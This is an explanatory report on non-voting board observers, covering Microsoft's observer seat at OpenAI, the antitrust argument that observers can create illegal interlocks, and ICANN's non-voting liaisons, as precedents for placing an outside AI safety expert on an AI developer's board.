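Real directors do not vote independently, because they read the same papers, hear the same presentation and influence each other. Suppose half of all proposals look good to everyone, and each director votes yes on these with probability 0.95. The other half look bad to everyone, and each director votes yes on these with probability 0.05. Each director still votes yes half the time overall, but the chance of a 4–4 split falls from 27 per cent to about 0.04 per cent.

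A single vote can also become far more important when directors with shared interests vote together. According to ECGI's *Board Dynamics over Startup Life Cycle*, the typical start-up board in the second and third rounds of fundraising has two investors, two founders and one independent director. If the founders and investors vote as opposing blocs, the independent director decides every dispute between them. An observer with equally good judgement could not cast that deciding vote.

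Many boards also avoid contested votes and talk until they reach a consensus. *Board Observers*, by Packin and Alon-Beck, describes the observer's role as "control without formal control" and lists consensus voting on start-up boards among the issues that need more study. Consensus helps an observer because anyone who takes part in the discussion helps to form the agreement. It helps a director more, because a director who won't agree forces the others to either change the plan or openly outvote a colleague. An observer who objects alone doesn't force that choice, since the directors already agree.

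The same difference applies when directors sign a written consent instead of meeting. Business Law Today describes these consents as unanimous, so a director can force a meeting by refusing to sign, while an observer may only find out what the directors have signed.

A vote also gives its holder advantages that the calculation leaves out. A director can trade support on one issue for a concession on another. A director can also vote against a proposal on the record, so that shareholders, regulators and any later court can see that somebody on the board thought it was wrong. Management has reason to return a director's calls even when no vote is due, because it will eventually need that director's support.

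### What studies have found

No study isolates the effect of an observer on a board's decisions. Researchers would need to compare similar boards with and without observers and know what each would otherwise have decided, but private companies rarely let outsiders read their minutes.

The nearest attempt is a study of activist investors that Lee and Muthyala describe on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A simple comparison could mislead, because activists might accept observer seats mainly at companies that were already in trouble. Lee and Muthyala therefore used differences in where the activists were based. Activists in regions with many shareholder lawsuits run a greater personal risk as directors, so they are more likely to accept an observer seat instead. The amount of litigation near an activist's office has no direct connection with the target company. The share-price reaction to observers chosen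 for this reason was still negative.

Companies with an activist's observer were also less likely to be taken over later, and more likely to go into liquidation or leave the stock exchange. Their return on assets tended to fall, though Lee and Muthyala accept that this does not prove the observers caused it. The results cast doubt on whether observers help activists make money. They are weaker evidence about safety experts as observers, because an expert who persuaded a board to delay a product might well reduce profits too.

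Research on investors with votes is more encouraging. *Venture Capitalists on Boards of Mature Public Firms* finds that research spending, innovation and operating performance rose after a venture capitalist became a director. The vote may not explain the contrast with observers, because a company that chooses a venture capitalist as a director differs in many ways from one that is fighting off an activist.

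*More than Money* uses a large sample of private companies, in the United States and abroad, whose median board had five members. Venture capitalists received a board seat in 43.9 per cent of their investments. The share was 61.5 per cent when they led the funding round and 35 per cent when they did not. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues also found that companies were more likely to be bought by a business backed by an investor on their own board. However, they studied directors, not observers, and did not test whether having these investors on the board improved a company's performance.

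Packin and Alon-Beck write in *The Impact Observer* that venture-backed companies with observers had fewer losses from cyber incidents and disclosed product-safety problems earlier. They cite their survey of venture funds, but it can't support the claim because, according to a footnote in the same article, it collected no performance metrics.

The best evidence on what people do without a vote comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its interest-rate committee has eight permanent voters, and the presidents of 11 regional banks share four more votes under a yearly rotation that has not changed since 1943. Those without a vote still attend and speak. Because the rotation decides who votes, Ehrmann and colleagues could compare the same people in years with and without a vote. They used transcripts of 160 meetings and, according to their VoxEU summary, about 2,800 speeches from 1994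 to 2013.

They tested whether presidents who lost their vote made up for it by arguing harder. They measured how closely a president's speeches and remarks in meetings followed the gap between unemployment in the president's region and in the country. The connection was stronger in years when the president had a vote, so presidents without one did less to press their region's case. This is consistent with the table above, where having a vote makes each successful argument more valuable.

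Ehrmann and colleagues cite earlier work by Meade, who found that non-voting Federal Reserve Bank presidents voiced more disagreement with the chairman's interest-rate proposals than voting presidents did. After the Federal Reserve began publishing full transcripts in 1993, non-voters became more willing to disagree aloud and voters became less willing. People without a vote may therefore object more readily but put less work into winning. An outside safety expert might behave differently, since these presidents have large staffs and know they will get their vote back. Neither finding shows whether the non-voters changed the interest rate.

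### Can an observer have too much influence?

Some investors and executives think that observers can have too much influence, since nobody elected them and they owe the company no duty of loyalty. Kellblog gives the example of an investor who has one of the five seats on a board and also has an observer. The investor has a fifth of the votes, but if the observer talks as freely as a director, the investor has a third of the voices in the discussion, even though the other shareholders agreed to only one seat. Thomvest Ventures quotes the investor Brad Feld as having become "very anti-board observer" over a few years.

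Packin and Alon-Beck acknowledge critics who see influential observers as "camouflaged" decision-makers. If a board follows an observer's advice and it turns out badly, the directors answer for the result, but the observer may not. An observer can also make directors less frank, because they may not want to admit doubts in front of someone who will report to an investor or might criticise the company in public.

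The usual reply is that directors remain free to reject an observer's advice, and that the law can treat an observer who effectively controls the board as a director. Gasaway and Winter note that the US securities regulator has taken a similar view under one provision: a person's title does not determine whether they are a director, but having confidential information and helping the board to form policy is not enough to make them one. This reply addresses the worry about hidden control fairly well, but not the worry that directors will hold back, because an observer can have that effect without influencing any decision.

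The objection to investors' observers is strongest when the company depends on the investor's money, because the directors may not feel free to refuse the investor. A safety expert who brings no money has less power to abuse. In Packin and Alon-Beck's survey of 11 practitioners, eight worried most that a mission observer would be merely symbolic, two that an observer would leak information or spy for investors, and only one that an observer would become a shadow director.

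Löflund and colleagues propose making observers more accountable without giving them a director's liability. They would limit how long an observer can serve, require more openness about the role and have shareholders vote on each appointment. A fixed term would suit a safety expert if the company could not end it early, but a shareholder vote would work less well because investors who want a faster launch would have a say in who warns the board against it.

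## What happened when Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI, and why did regulators object?

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, held a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. Competition regulators were already worried about how close the two companies had become. In January 2025, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued in court that an observer can break the law against competitors sharing directors, because the seat may give one company access to the other's confidential plans. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

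### How Microsoft got the seat

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023 but had no place on its board. The board belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the for-profit company Microsoft had invested in. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, got a warning call only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, according to court filings reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire. Nadella later testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least", and that a director should have contacted OpenAI's largest investor first (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

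Over the following weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion, and Nadella announced he was ready to hire Altman. Hundreds of OpenAI employees said they would follow Altman. On 21 November OpenAI announced he would return under a new board. In a podcast interview that month, reported by GeekWire, Nadella said Microsoft was "never going to get back into a situation where we get surprised".

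On 29 November Altman told staff that the new board would include Microsoft as a non-voting observer, with access to confidential information, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023). The seat went to Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who worked on partnerships and operations.

Even if Microsoft had already held an observer seat, it might still have been surprised by Altman's dismissal, the event that led it to want one. The four directors who dismissed him did so without telling the board's other two members, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and they could have kept it from an observer too. The old board was also poorly informed. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, so an observer who relied on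 the board's papers would also have missed it.

### Why Microsoft gave up the seat

Microsoft gave up the seat in a letter to OpenAI on 9 July 2024, effective immediately. According to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*, Microsoft said it had accepted the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, and that the seat had offered insight into the board's work "without compromising its independence". It said it had since seen "significant progress" and become confident in the company's direction, so it no longer considered its "limited role as an observer" necessary.

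These reasons make sense if Microsoft wanted the seat mainly to watch an unstable board, but they do not explain why Apple never took up a seat of its own. Apple had agreed in June 2024 to build ChatGPT into its phones and computers, and a week before Microsoft's letter, Bloomberg reported that the Apple executive Phil Schiller would get an observer seat. OpenAI then said it would have no observers once Microsoft left. Microsoft's satisfaction with the new board would not have required OpenAI to change its policy towards all its partners.

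Pressure from regulators more likely explains why Microsoft gave up the seat. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, reported that authorities in the United States and Europe had expressed concern about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. US officials were investigating whether Microsoft dominated the AI industry, and whether it should have notified them of a deal with another developer, Inflection AI. The European Union planned to ask Microsoft's rivals about OpenAI's exclusive use of Microsoft's technology, and the UK's competition regulator was considering a deeper investigation of the partnership.

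These concerns were mostly about the whole relationship, in which Microsoft invested in OpenAI, supplied it with computing power and sold products built on its models. The observer seat was a small part of this relationship, but the easiest to give up. *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing* (Meyer, 2024) noted that European officials had already dropped one inquiry because they accepted that Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI, but had then begun a wider review of AI partnerships.

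Having both Microsoft and Apple at board meetings would also have made it hard for directors to discuss prices or product plans, because the two companies compete with each other and both were customers of OpenAI. A retired board chair who wrote to Meyer doubted that directors could speak candidly in front of customers or even large shareholders. He was happy to meet customers for a limited time about a defined subject, but not to let them attend board meetings.

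OpenAI adopted something close to that, replacing the observer seats with regular stakeholder meetings for partners and investors, including the venture firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures, to report on its progress and work together on safety and security. At such meetings, the company chooses what to present and usually presents it after the directors have decided. An observer can watch the directors deliberate and compare the board papers with what management tells them. Losing that access may matter little to a partner that mainly wants to plan its own products, but it would matter much more to anyone trying to judge whether the board is supervising management properly.

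### What the Musk trial revealed

The seat later became part of a lawsuit. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had donated to, and in November he added Microsoft and Templeton as defendants. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks, jurors found that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (The American Lawyer, *Litigators of the Week*, 2026).

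The litigation made public hundreds of emails, text messages and depositions, but GeekWire's review of more than 200 of the documents does not mention Templeton. Neither do the accounts of Nadella's testimony in GeekWire, Courthouse News and Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026). This does not mean she did nothing as an observer, because the judge had dismissed the claim about the seat a year before the trial, and neither side needed to prove what she had read, asked or reported back to Microsoft.

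The trial evidence is much better on how Microsoft influenced OpenAI without a seat. On 21 November 2023, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible new directors by text with Nadella, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott and its president Brad Smith. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the exhibit that contains the candidates' names. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Neither joined the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024.

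Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers was "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. That may be true, but OpenAI had good reason to listen to a company that was supplying its computers and had just offered jobs to its entire staff. Desmond-Hellmann became a director while Templeton held the seat, but Nadella had proposed her before the seat existed, so we can't infer anything about Templeton's influence from her appointment.

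Nadella said he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Regulators later objected to observers for much the same reason.

Microsoft also had contractual power over some decisions. Under the agreement for its first investment in 2019, OpenAI needed its outside investors' approval for "Major Decisions", which included changes to its structure, mergers and dissolution. The investors voted in proportion to the money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the total, so it could block any of these decisions alone. This power evidently did not cover dismissing a chief executive, but it did cover OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, as Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, confirmed in a deposition. The restructuring therefore needed Microsoft's consent, even though Microsoft had no vote on the board and no longer had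 an observer.

Microsoft had other ways to get information. It obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. Engineers working there every day would probably learn more about the technology than a vice president who attended board meetings. But they would be less likely to hear the directors discuss a new funding round or a disagreement with Altman, so Microsoft may still have learned more about those subjects through the observer seat.

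### What section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids

The American law at issue is section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids a person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Lawyers call such a link an interlocking directorate. Someone who sits on both boards could coordinate the companies' decisions or carry confidential information between them. Congress wanted to remove that opportunity before any harm occurred, so the government does not have to show that the link harmed competition.

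Small companies and small overlaps are exempt. In early 2025 each corporation had to have more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits, which is roughly the value of the shareholders' stake on its books. Even then, the ban did not apply if any one of these conditions was met:

- either company's sales in competition with the other were below $4,855,900;
- either company's competing sales were below 2 per cent of its total sales;
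- each company's competing sales were below 4 per cent of its total sales.

The percentages could help a very large company. A company with total sales of $200 billion could sell almost $4 billion of products in competition with a smaller rival and still be exempt under the second condition. Musk's claim about Microsoft and OpenAI didn't get far enough for a court to decide whether one of these exemptions applied.

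The usual remedy for a breach is for the person to leave one of the boards. But the law firm Cadwalader warns in *FTC & DOJ* (2025) that a shared director can also help prove an illegal agreement between the companies, which can lead to damages or criminal fines.

### The agencies' argument about observers

Musk's amended complaint alleged two interlocks between Microsoft and OpenAI. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had been a voting director of both until March 2023. Templeton had been an OpenAI observer while she was a Microsoft executive. In November 2024 Musk and xAI asked for an injunction to prevent further interlocks and to stop Microsoft and OpenAI from benefiting from any sensitive information they had exchanged.

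On 10 January 2025, the two US competition agencies, the Department of Justice and the FTC, gave the court their view of the law in the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). They took no position on the facts, so they did not accuse Microsoft, OpenAI or Templeton of breaking the law.

In their argument about observers, the agencies first cited *TRW v. FTC* (1981), in which the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that section 8 applies to corporations that choose directors as well as to the directors. A company can therefore break the law by sending an agent to sit on a competitor's board, even if the agent is not one of its own directors. The agencies also cited *Square D v. Schneider* (1991), in which a New York federal court refused to let a company escape liability by calling its agents on the board something other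 than directors or officers. They concluded that a person "cannot evade liability" by serving as an observer on a competitor's board.

In the next paragraph the agencies were more cautious, writing that an observer "may be" a director under section 8 "in certain circumstances". Their example was a company that uses an observer to get into a meeting from which the ban on interlocks would otherwise exclude it. They asked the judge to look at the facts of each case. This is narrower than the claim in the title of Cadwalader's memo to clients, that "Board Observers Are Subject to" the prohibition. The agencies' position leaves room for an observer whom the company keeps out of every discussion of competitive matters, though they did not explain how much a company would have to withhold.

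The argument's main weakness is that section 8 mentions only directors and officers. The agencies cited no case in which a court had treated a non-voting person as a director under that section. They also did not mention *Obasi*, in which the Third Circuit had held that observers were too unlike directors to be liable under securities law, mainly because they could not vote.

*Obasi* does not settle the matter, because the two laws have different purposes. Section 11 of the Securities Act governs who is liable for false statements to investors, so it is reasonable to ask whether an observer had a director's powers. Section 8 is partly meant to stop competitors from exchanging confidential information, which a person can do just as well without a vote. An observer from a competitor may even be more likely than a director to pass it on. Templeton, for example, worked for Microsoft, and her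 seat did not by itself give her a director's duty of loyalty to OpenAI.

The agencies' second argument relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" more generally. The FTC claims that section 5 covers some interlocks that fall outside the wording of section 8. In a 2023 settlement over the natural gas producer EQT, three commissioners had warned that appointing an observer at a rival could give two competitors access to each other's private information and influence over each other's decisions. One of the three, Rebecca Slaughter, had joined fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra in 2020 in objecting to an observer arrangement between the tobacco company Altria and the e-cigarette maker Juul. They wrote that observers "don't have a vote" but "certainly have a say".

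The FTC's two Republican commissioners supported the January 2025 filing but not all of its reasoning. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson wrote that he would have left out the section 5 argument. Musk had brought the related claim under a California law, and Ferguson did not think the FTC had a direct interest in how a court interpreted that law. He added that the argument did not necessarily describe the law correctly. He agreed to the filing because he considered the remaining issues, including section 8, important.

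Cadwalader pointed out that every commissioner supported the position on observers, including Ferguson, whom Donald Trump had chosen as the FTC's next chair. That made the new administration less likely to abandon it. But Ferguson does not discuss observers in his one-page statement, which he opens by welcoming the chance to defend Musk after what he calls the FTC's "multi-year war" against him. The statement is weak evidence that he had thought hard about whether an observer is a director.

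### The March 2025 ruling

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025 and dismissed the section 8 claim. She did not decide whether Templeton counted as a director, because both Templeton and Hoffman had left OpenAI's board before Musk made the claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

Her reasoning depended on a distinction between standing and mootness. To have standing, a plaintiff seeking an injunction must show a present or threatened injury when the claim begins. A case becomes moot if the dispute disappears later. Courts are reluctant to find a case moot merely because the defendant has stopped the disputed conduct, since the defendant could resume it once the case ends. Musk's lawyers and the agencies both relied on that principle. The agencies cited *TRW*, in which the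 appeals court refused to call the case moot even though the director had resigned before the FTC filed its complaint.

Gonzalez Rogers answered that the principle can preserve an existing claim but not create one. Musk's original complaint, filed within a month of Templeton's departure, did not mention section 8. He added the claim on 14 November 2024, four months after she left and more than a year and a half after Hoffman did. "There was no claim to moot," the judge wrote. She thought that following *TRW* would conflict with later Supreme Court decisions, especially *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), which held that past illegal conduct does not by itself entitle a plaintiff to an injunction.

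Musk could still have won by showing that a new interlock was likely. His lawyers offered interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board, but the judge found these insufficient. They also argued that Templeton had left only because regulators had become suspicious. This is the common explanation for Microsoft's departure and may well be right, but they gave the judge no concrete evidence for it.

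The agencies had raised another possible injury, that even after its representative has left the board, a competitor may keep using what it learned. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss this in her section on interlocks, and Musk would have had difficulty proving it without knowing what Templeton had seen. Under the ruling, a company can often avoid a private lawsuit over an observer by ending the arrangement before anyone sues. Since most companies would rather give up a seat than fight over it, the courts may have few chances to settle the question.

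### Where the agencies stood in 2026

The agencies still appeared to hold their broad view of section 8 in 2026. That January, in *All A-Board* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner advised private investors on how the agencies had extended the law. According to a summary by PYMNTS, this included applying it to observers without voting rights.

Recent enforcement has mostly concerned directors. When three people resigned from the board of the healthcare company Sevita in 2025, the FTC said it was committed to enforcing the ban. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was investigating the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Stan, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe*). One partner was a director of the data company Databricks, and another was a director of its competitor Fivetran.

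The clearest action on observers came slightly earlier, in December 2024, when the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of Epic Games, an American video game company, in response to a Justice Department inquiry. Tencent also gave up its right to appoint directors or observers to the board on its own. The department evidently thought that replacing the directors with observers would not solve the problem. But Tencent agreed to the change without a court ruling, so the case does not establish that the law requires it.

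Competitors are often linked through their investors. Garfinkle (2026), in *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*, describes a *Columbia Law Review* study of more than 75,000 companies. The study found 1,777 cases in which one person sat on the boards of two direct competitors, and 4,632 in which two employees of the same investment firm sat on the boards of competitors. If the agencies began to enforce the rule strictly against observers as well, it could affect many more venture firms.

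The agencies' view would also affect outside safety experts. An academic who observes at one AI developer and has no role at another creates no interlock, but an expert who observed at two competing developers could be in the same position as a director of both. That expert would be especially well placed to notice if one company dropped a precaution the other still took, but would also know both companies' launch plans, which is what section 8 is meant to prevent. A developer that wanted to share an observer with a competitor would need legal advice first, and would probably have to limit the seat to safety matters.

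### National-security reviews of foreign investors

US law on foreign investment is much clearer about observers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can block or impose conditions on foreign purchases of American companies. It originally reviewed only deals that gave a foreigner control, but the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended its authority to some smaller investments in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

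The committee can now review a small investment in one of these companies if it gives the foreign investor access to important non-public technical information, a role in certain major decisions, or a seat on the board. The Act treats the right to appoint an observer the same as the right to appoint a director, so a foreign investor in an American AI developer cannot avoid the rule merely by giving up the vote. There are exceptions, including for some foreigners who invest through American-run funds, and a review does not mean that the committee will object.

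Both sides of the argument over section 8 could cite this law. The agencies could say that Congress has recognised an observer seat as a serious form of access. A company could answer that Congress knows how to include observers when it wants to, and did not do so in section 8. The company's argument seems stronger as a reading of the text, although a law written in 2018 is an uncertain guide to what Congress meant in 1914.

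The committee also uses observers itself. In the Nano Dimension case, it wanted one on the company's board to watch for breaches of export controls. It therefore treats observers as an effective way to get information out of a boardroom, whether for a foreign investor or the US government.

### What investors in other AI developers have

Large investors in AI developers do not always get an observer seat like Microsoft's. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic in March 2025 but had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to an observer, according to legal filings obtained by *The New York Times*. Amazon also had no board seat when it completed its first $4 billion investment in March 2024.

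Regulators still examined these partnerships. In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that neither of Anthropic's qualified for a full merger investigation. It reached the same result for Microsoft and OpenAI on 5 March 2025, the day after the ruling in California. It concluded that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, four years before Templeton took her seat, but had never gained control of the company.

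In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on all three partnerships. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to be consulted or to exercise some control, and warned that the partnerships could give these companies sensitive technical and business information. A company that hosts a developer's models, helps design its chips and sells its products already learns a great deal, and an observer seat would add legal risk. This may be one reason a large investor would do without a seat.

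### Does the seat bring influence as well as information?

The regulators' position and OpenAI's conduct both support the view that an observer seat gives access to valuable information. In a statement to the court in Musk's case, Altman said that OpenAI had told certain investors with continuing access to confidential information that they would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor. These investors were not necessarily observers, but OpenAI clearly thought that a competitor could use what it tells its investors.

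Influence is harder to infer. The commissioners in the Altria and EQT cases believed that observers can affect decisions, and they may be right. But competition law of this kind deals with what might happen, so an official can reasonably object to a seat because the observer could persuade the directors, without knowing whether any observer has done so. No regulator has published evidence of what Templeton learned either, but an observer receives board papers under the terms of the seat, while influence depends on whether the directors choose to listen.

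Microsoft's readiness to leave also suggests that its influence did not depend much on the seat. It kept its veto over major decisions, its employees inside OpenAI and its role as a supplier of computing power. The seat may instead have been useful but become too risky with so many regulators watching, and the public evidence does not rule this out. Either way, Microsoft could give up its observer and still have OpenAI's attention, because it had other sources of power that an outside safety expert in the same seat would lack.

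## What do non-voting seats in other institutions show?

Security specialists have held a non-voting seat on the board of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, since at least 2008. They have none of the money or contracts that made OpenAI listen to Microsoft, so they are a closer precedent than Microsoft for an outside safety expert. ICANN's directors say they rely heavily on the person in the seat. But that person represents a committee that publishes its advice, and the committee's part in ICANN's decisions is much easier to trace than the individual's. In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves US intelligence agencies, also uses observer seats for purposes other than profit. Norwegian and French law give non-voting seats to employees.

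### The liaisons on ICANN's board

ICANN manages the top level of the system that turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. Its board has 16 voting directors and four non-voting liaisons. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, three advisory committees appoint one liaison each. The committees represent governments, the operators of the root servers (the computers that hold the top-level directory), and security specialists. The fourth liaison comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards.

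The security specialists belong to the Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC), which has advised ICANN since 2002. In 2018 it had 37 volunteer members and had published 100 reports, advisories and comments, according to Hershkop, Llop and colleagues (2018) in *Independent Review of the ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee*.

Liaisons may attend board meetings, "participate in Board discussions and deliberations", read the directors' papers and use them to consult the committee that appointed them. The board sets the conditions for reading and using the papers, so it could restrict both, but the basic rights are still stronger than those in the venture capital industry's model clause.

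| | ICANN liaison | Observer under the model clause |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking at meetings | A right | Not mentioned |
| Notice of meetings | Same minimum notice as directors | May arrive after the directors' notice |
| Consulting others about board papers | Allowed with the appointing committee | Investor may consult its lawyers, accountants and partners |
| Removal against the appointing body's wishes | Needs three-quarters of all directors | Not mentioned, but the seat ends if the investor sells too many shares |

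The right to consult would be especially useful to a safety expert. A liaison who doubts a technical claim in a board paper can ask 36 other specialists about it, if the board's conditions allow. A lone observer under an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have to rely on their own knowledge.

The removal rule also protects a liaison who annoys the board. The directors must first ask the appointing committee to remove its liaison. If the committee doesn't do so promptly, the board can remove the liaison only if 12 of the 16 directors vote to. The directors can't remove the governments' liaison, but they can ask the governments to consider a replacement.

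In 2009 ICANN's board let liaisons join some of its committees as non-voting members, according to *Appointment of Liaisons to Board Committees* (2009). ICANN's *Minutes* (2018) show that by September 2018 Kaveh Ranjbar, the liaison for the root-server operators, was chairing the board's technical committee. A chair normally has considerable control over what a committee discusses, so Ranjbar could influence what the committee's directors heard even though he had no vote.

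Liaisons still lack some of a director's rights. Only directors can inspect ICANN's records, and directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing. The liaisons' legal duties are also uncertain. According to a comment on ICANN's draft *Who We Are and What We Do, Page 5*, ICANN's lawyers firmly deny that liaisons have fiduciary duties but accept that liaisons must act with care. The commenter adds that no court has tested this.

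### How security advice reached the board: the change of the root key

Digital signatures let a computer check that the answer to a domain-name query is genuine. The single cryptographic key at the top of this system, called the root key signing key, came into use in 2010. ICANN planned to replace it for the first time on 11 October 2017. The computers that check signatures, called validators, needed a copy of the new key before that date. A validator with only the old key could not look up any domain name, and the people relying on it would lose access to most of the internet until someone corrected its settings.

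In late August 2017, engineers who had been measuring the preparations told ICANN that six to eight per cent of the validators reporting their keys had only the old one. They reported this on the industry website CircleID (2017). On 23 September the board nevertheless directed ICANN's staff to change the key "as soon as is practical". The chief executive had told the directors that contingency plans were in place, and that he would go ahead unless doing so significantly affected the system's stability (ICANN (2017)). Within a week ICANN had postponed the change.

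The measurements explain the delay better than anything a liaison might have said. ICANN had had them for almost four weeks when its board passed the resolution. If nobody had shown them to the board by then, a liaison who relied on board papers would have missed them too. If the directors and liaisons had seen them, having a liaison present did not stop the board from passing the resolution.

According to ICANN's *Proceeding with KSK Rollover*, ICANN wrote a revised plan for October 2018, and this time the board asked three expert committees for advice. The root-server committee replied on 7 August. It thought there was little risk that badly configured computers would flood the root servers with requests after the change, as some engineers feared (ICANN (2018)). A committee that reviews changes to the top-level directory replied three days later, and SSAC (2018) published its comment on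 20 August.

Five members of the security committee dissented. They thought keeping to the schedule was riskier than postponing again and using newer measuring techniques to find the people who would be affected. The committee included the dissent in its published comment. ICANN also recorded the dissent in its public tracker of the advice it receives, and noted there that the comment required no action from the board.

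Ranjbar chaired a meeting of the board's technical committee on 14 September. Ram Mohan, the security committee's liaison, attended that meeting and the full board meeting in Belgium two days later (ICANN's *Minutes* (2018)). The board approved the change. One director, Avri Doria, voted against it, and one other reportedly abstained (Murphy (2018), *KSK vote was NOT unanimous*). Doria published a statement objecting that there had been no external, peer-reviewed study of the risks.

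The committee's part in this decision is clear. The board asked for its advice, received a dated document, and could read both the majority's view and the dissent before voting. Mohan's part is harder to judge, because the attendance list doesn't show what he said or whether he changed anyone's mind. He may have made the advice much easier for the directors to understand, or he may have said nothing important. The public documents and the result are consistent with both.

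Doria could record her objection by voting. The five dissenting specialists had no votes on the board, but they could record their objections through their committee. A lone observer at a company normally can do neither, so outsiders may never know that anyone objected.

Publishing the experts' advice also lets people check it afterwards. Domain Incite reported that after the change on 11 October, the company that runs two of the root servers saw daily requests for signature data rise from 15 million to 1.15 billion. The root-server committee had written that a surge was unlikely, so ICANN could learn from the mistake. The committee had also predicted no effect on stability, which the rise in requests does not by itself disprove.

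### What reviewers said about the liaisons

In 2008 two consultancies, the Boston Consulting Group and Colin Carter & Associates, reviewed ICANN's board and recommended making it smaller. They suggested moving the liaisons off the board and into a group of experts whom directors could consult when necessary. Governments would keep one observer, and the technical community might get another.

A working group of current and former board members disagreed in its draft final report, published by ICANN (2009). The group thought the individual liaisons served the board well in many ways. But some members believed the system worked badly for both sides: information did not flow well between the board and the committees, and liaisons sat through many meetings that had little to do with their expertise. The group rejected the idea of inviting liaisons only to relevant meetings because they "need continuity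 in order to be of real value".

That argument also applies to a safety expert. If a company invites the expert only when it thinks a subject concerns safety, the expert will miss the discussions of budgets, hiring and launch dates where a safety problem may begin. The company would also decide which subjects count. But attending every meeting takes time, and an expert with another full-time job may not read several hundred pages of papers before each one.

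The working group recommended that a voting director replace the liaison for At-Large, ICANN's name for the community of ordinary internet users. Some members objected that an advisory committee should not get a vote, but the majority supported the change. The At-Large community now nominates one of the 16 directors. The group left the technical liaisons without votes.

Reviewers of the root-server committee were more worried about relying on one person. Westlake Consulting's *Independent Review of the RSSAC* (2009) found that the committee's minutes contained no instructions for its liaison to take particular messages to the board, so communication "depended heavily on the individual concerned". The reviewers praised the liaison then in office, but thought the arrangement was too informal for such important matters. They recommended a job description, and written requests that the board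 and the committee would have to answer.

A liaison had not been enough to get the two sides talking. When the reviewers asked why the committee did so little, the operators' side told them "The Board never asks us anything", while people at ICANN said the operators never told them anything. The reviewers concluded that experts should not wait for questions, because a board "cannot 'know what it doesn't know'". A safety observer who speaks only when a director asks would have the same problem.

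Nine years later, Hershkop and colleagues interviewed 42 people, including current and former directors and members of the security committee, and surveyed 52 people online. The board members they interviewed all said the security liaison was important and valuable. The liaison summarized the committee's technical documents, pointed out what mattered most, and helped directors work out when and how to ask for advice.

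This is the strongest evidence that an expert without a vote can be useful to a board, but it consists of opinions. The review did not compare decisions made with and without a liaison. Some interviewees were recommended by the review's working party and other people at ICANN, although the reviewers looked for people with competing views. The directors were also praising someone who explained difficult documents to them, and they might have been less enthusiastic about a liaison who often told them to stop what they were doing.

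The same review found that directors could value advice and still take a long time to act on it. Members of the security committee's working party found that the board sometimes took more than two years to pass a resolution on the committee's advice, and carrying it out could then take more than another year. At the end of July 2018, the tracker listed 46 open items of advice from the committee, 27 of which ICANN had accepted but not finished carrying out. An AI developer can release several generations of models in two years, so advice that waited that long would often be useless.

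Most of the 19 people who answered a survey question about the committee's advice said that the board implemented it often, very often or all the time. The complaints about delay could still be right, because a board can accept nearly all the advice it gets and act on it slowly. The directors also complained that the committee worked by consensus and that its advice could arrive too late for their decisions. Some wanted a "quick look" at an issue, even if it meant hearing several conflicting opinions. A lone expert can give an opinion during the meeting, which is an advantage over a committee, but nobody else will have checked that opinion.

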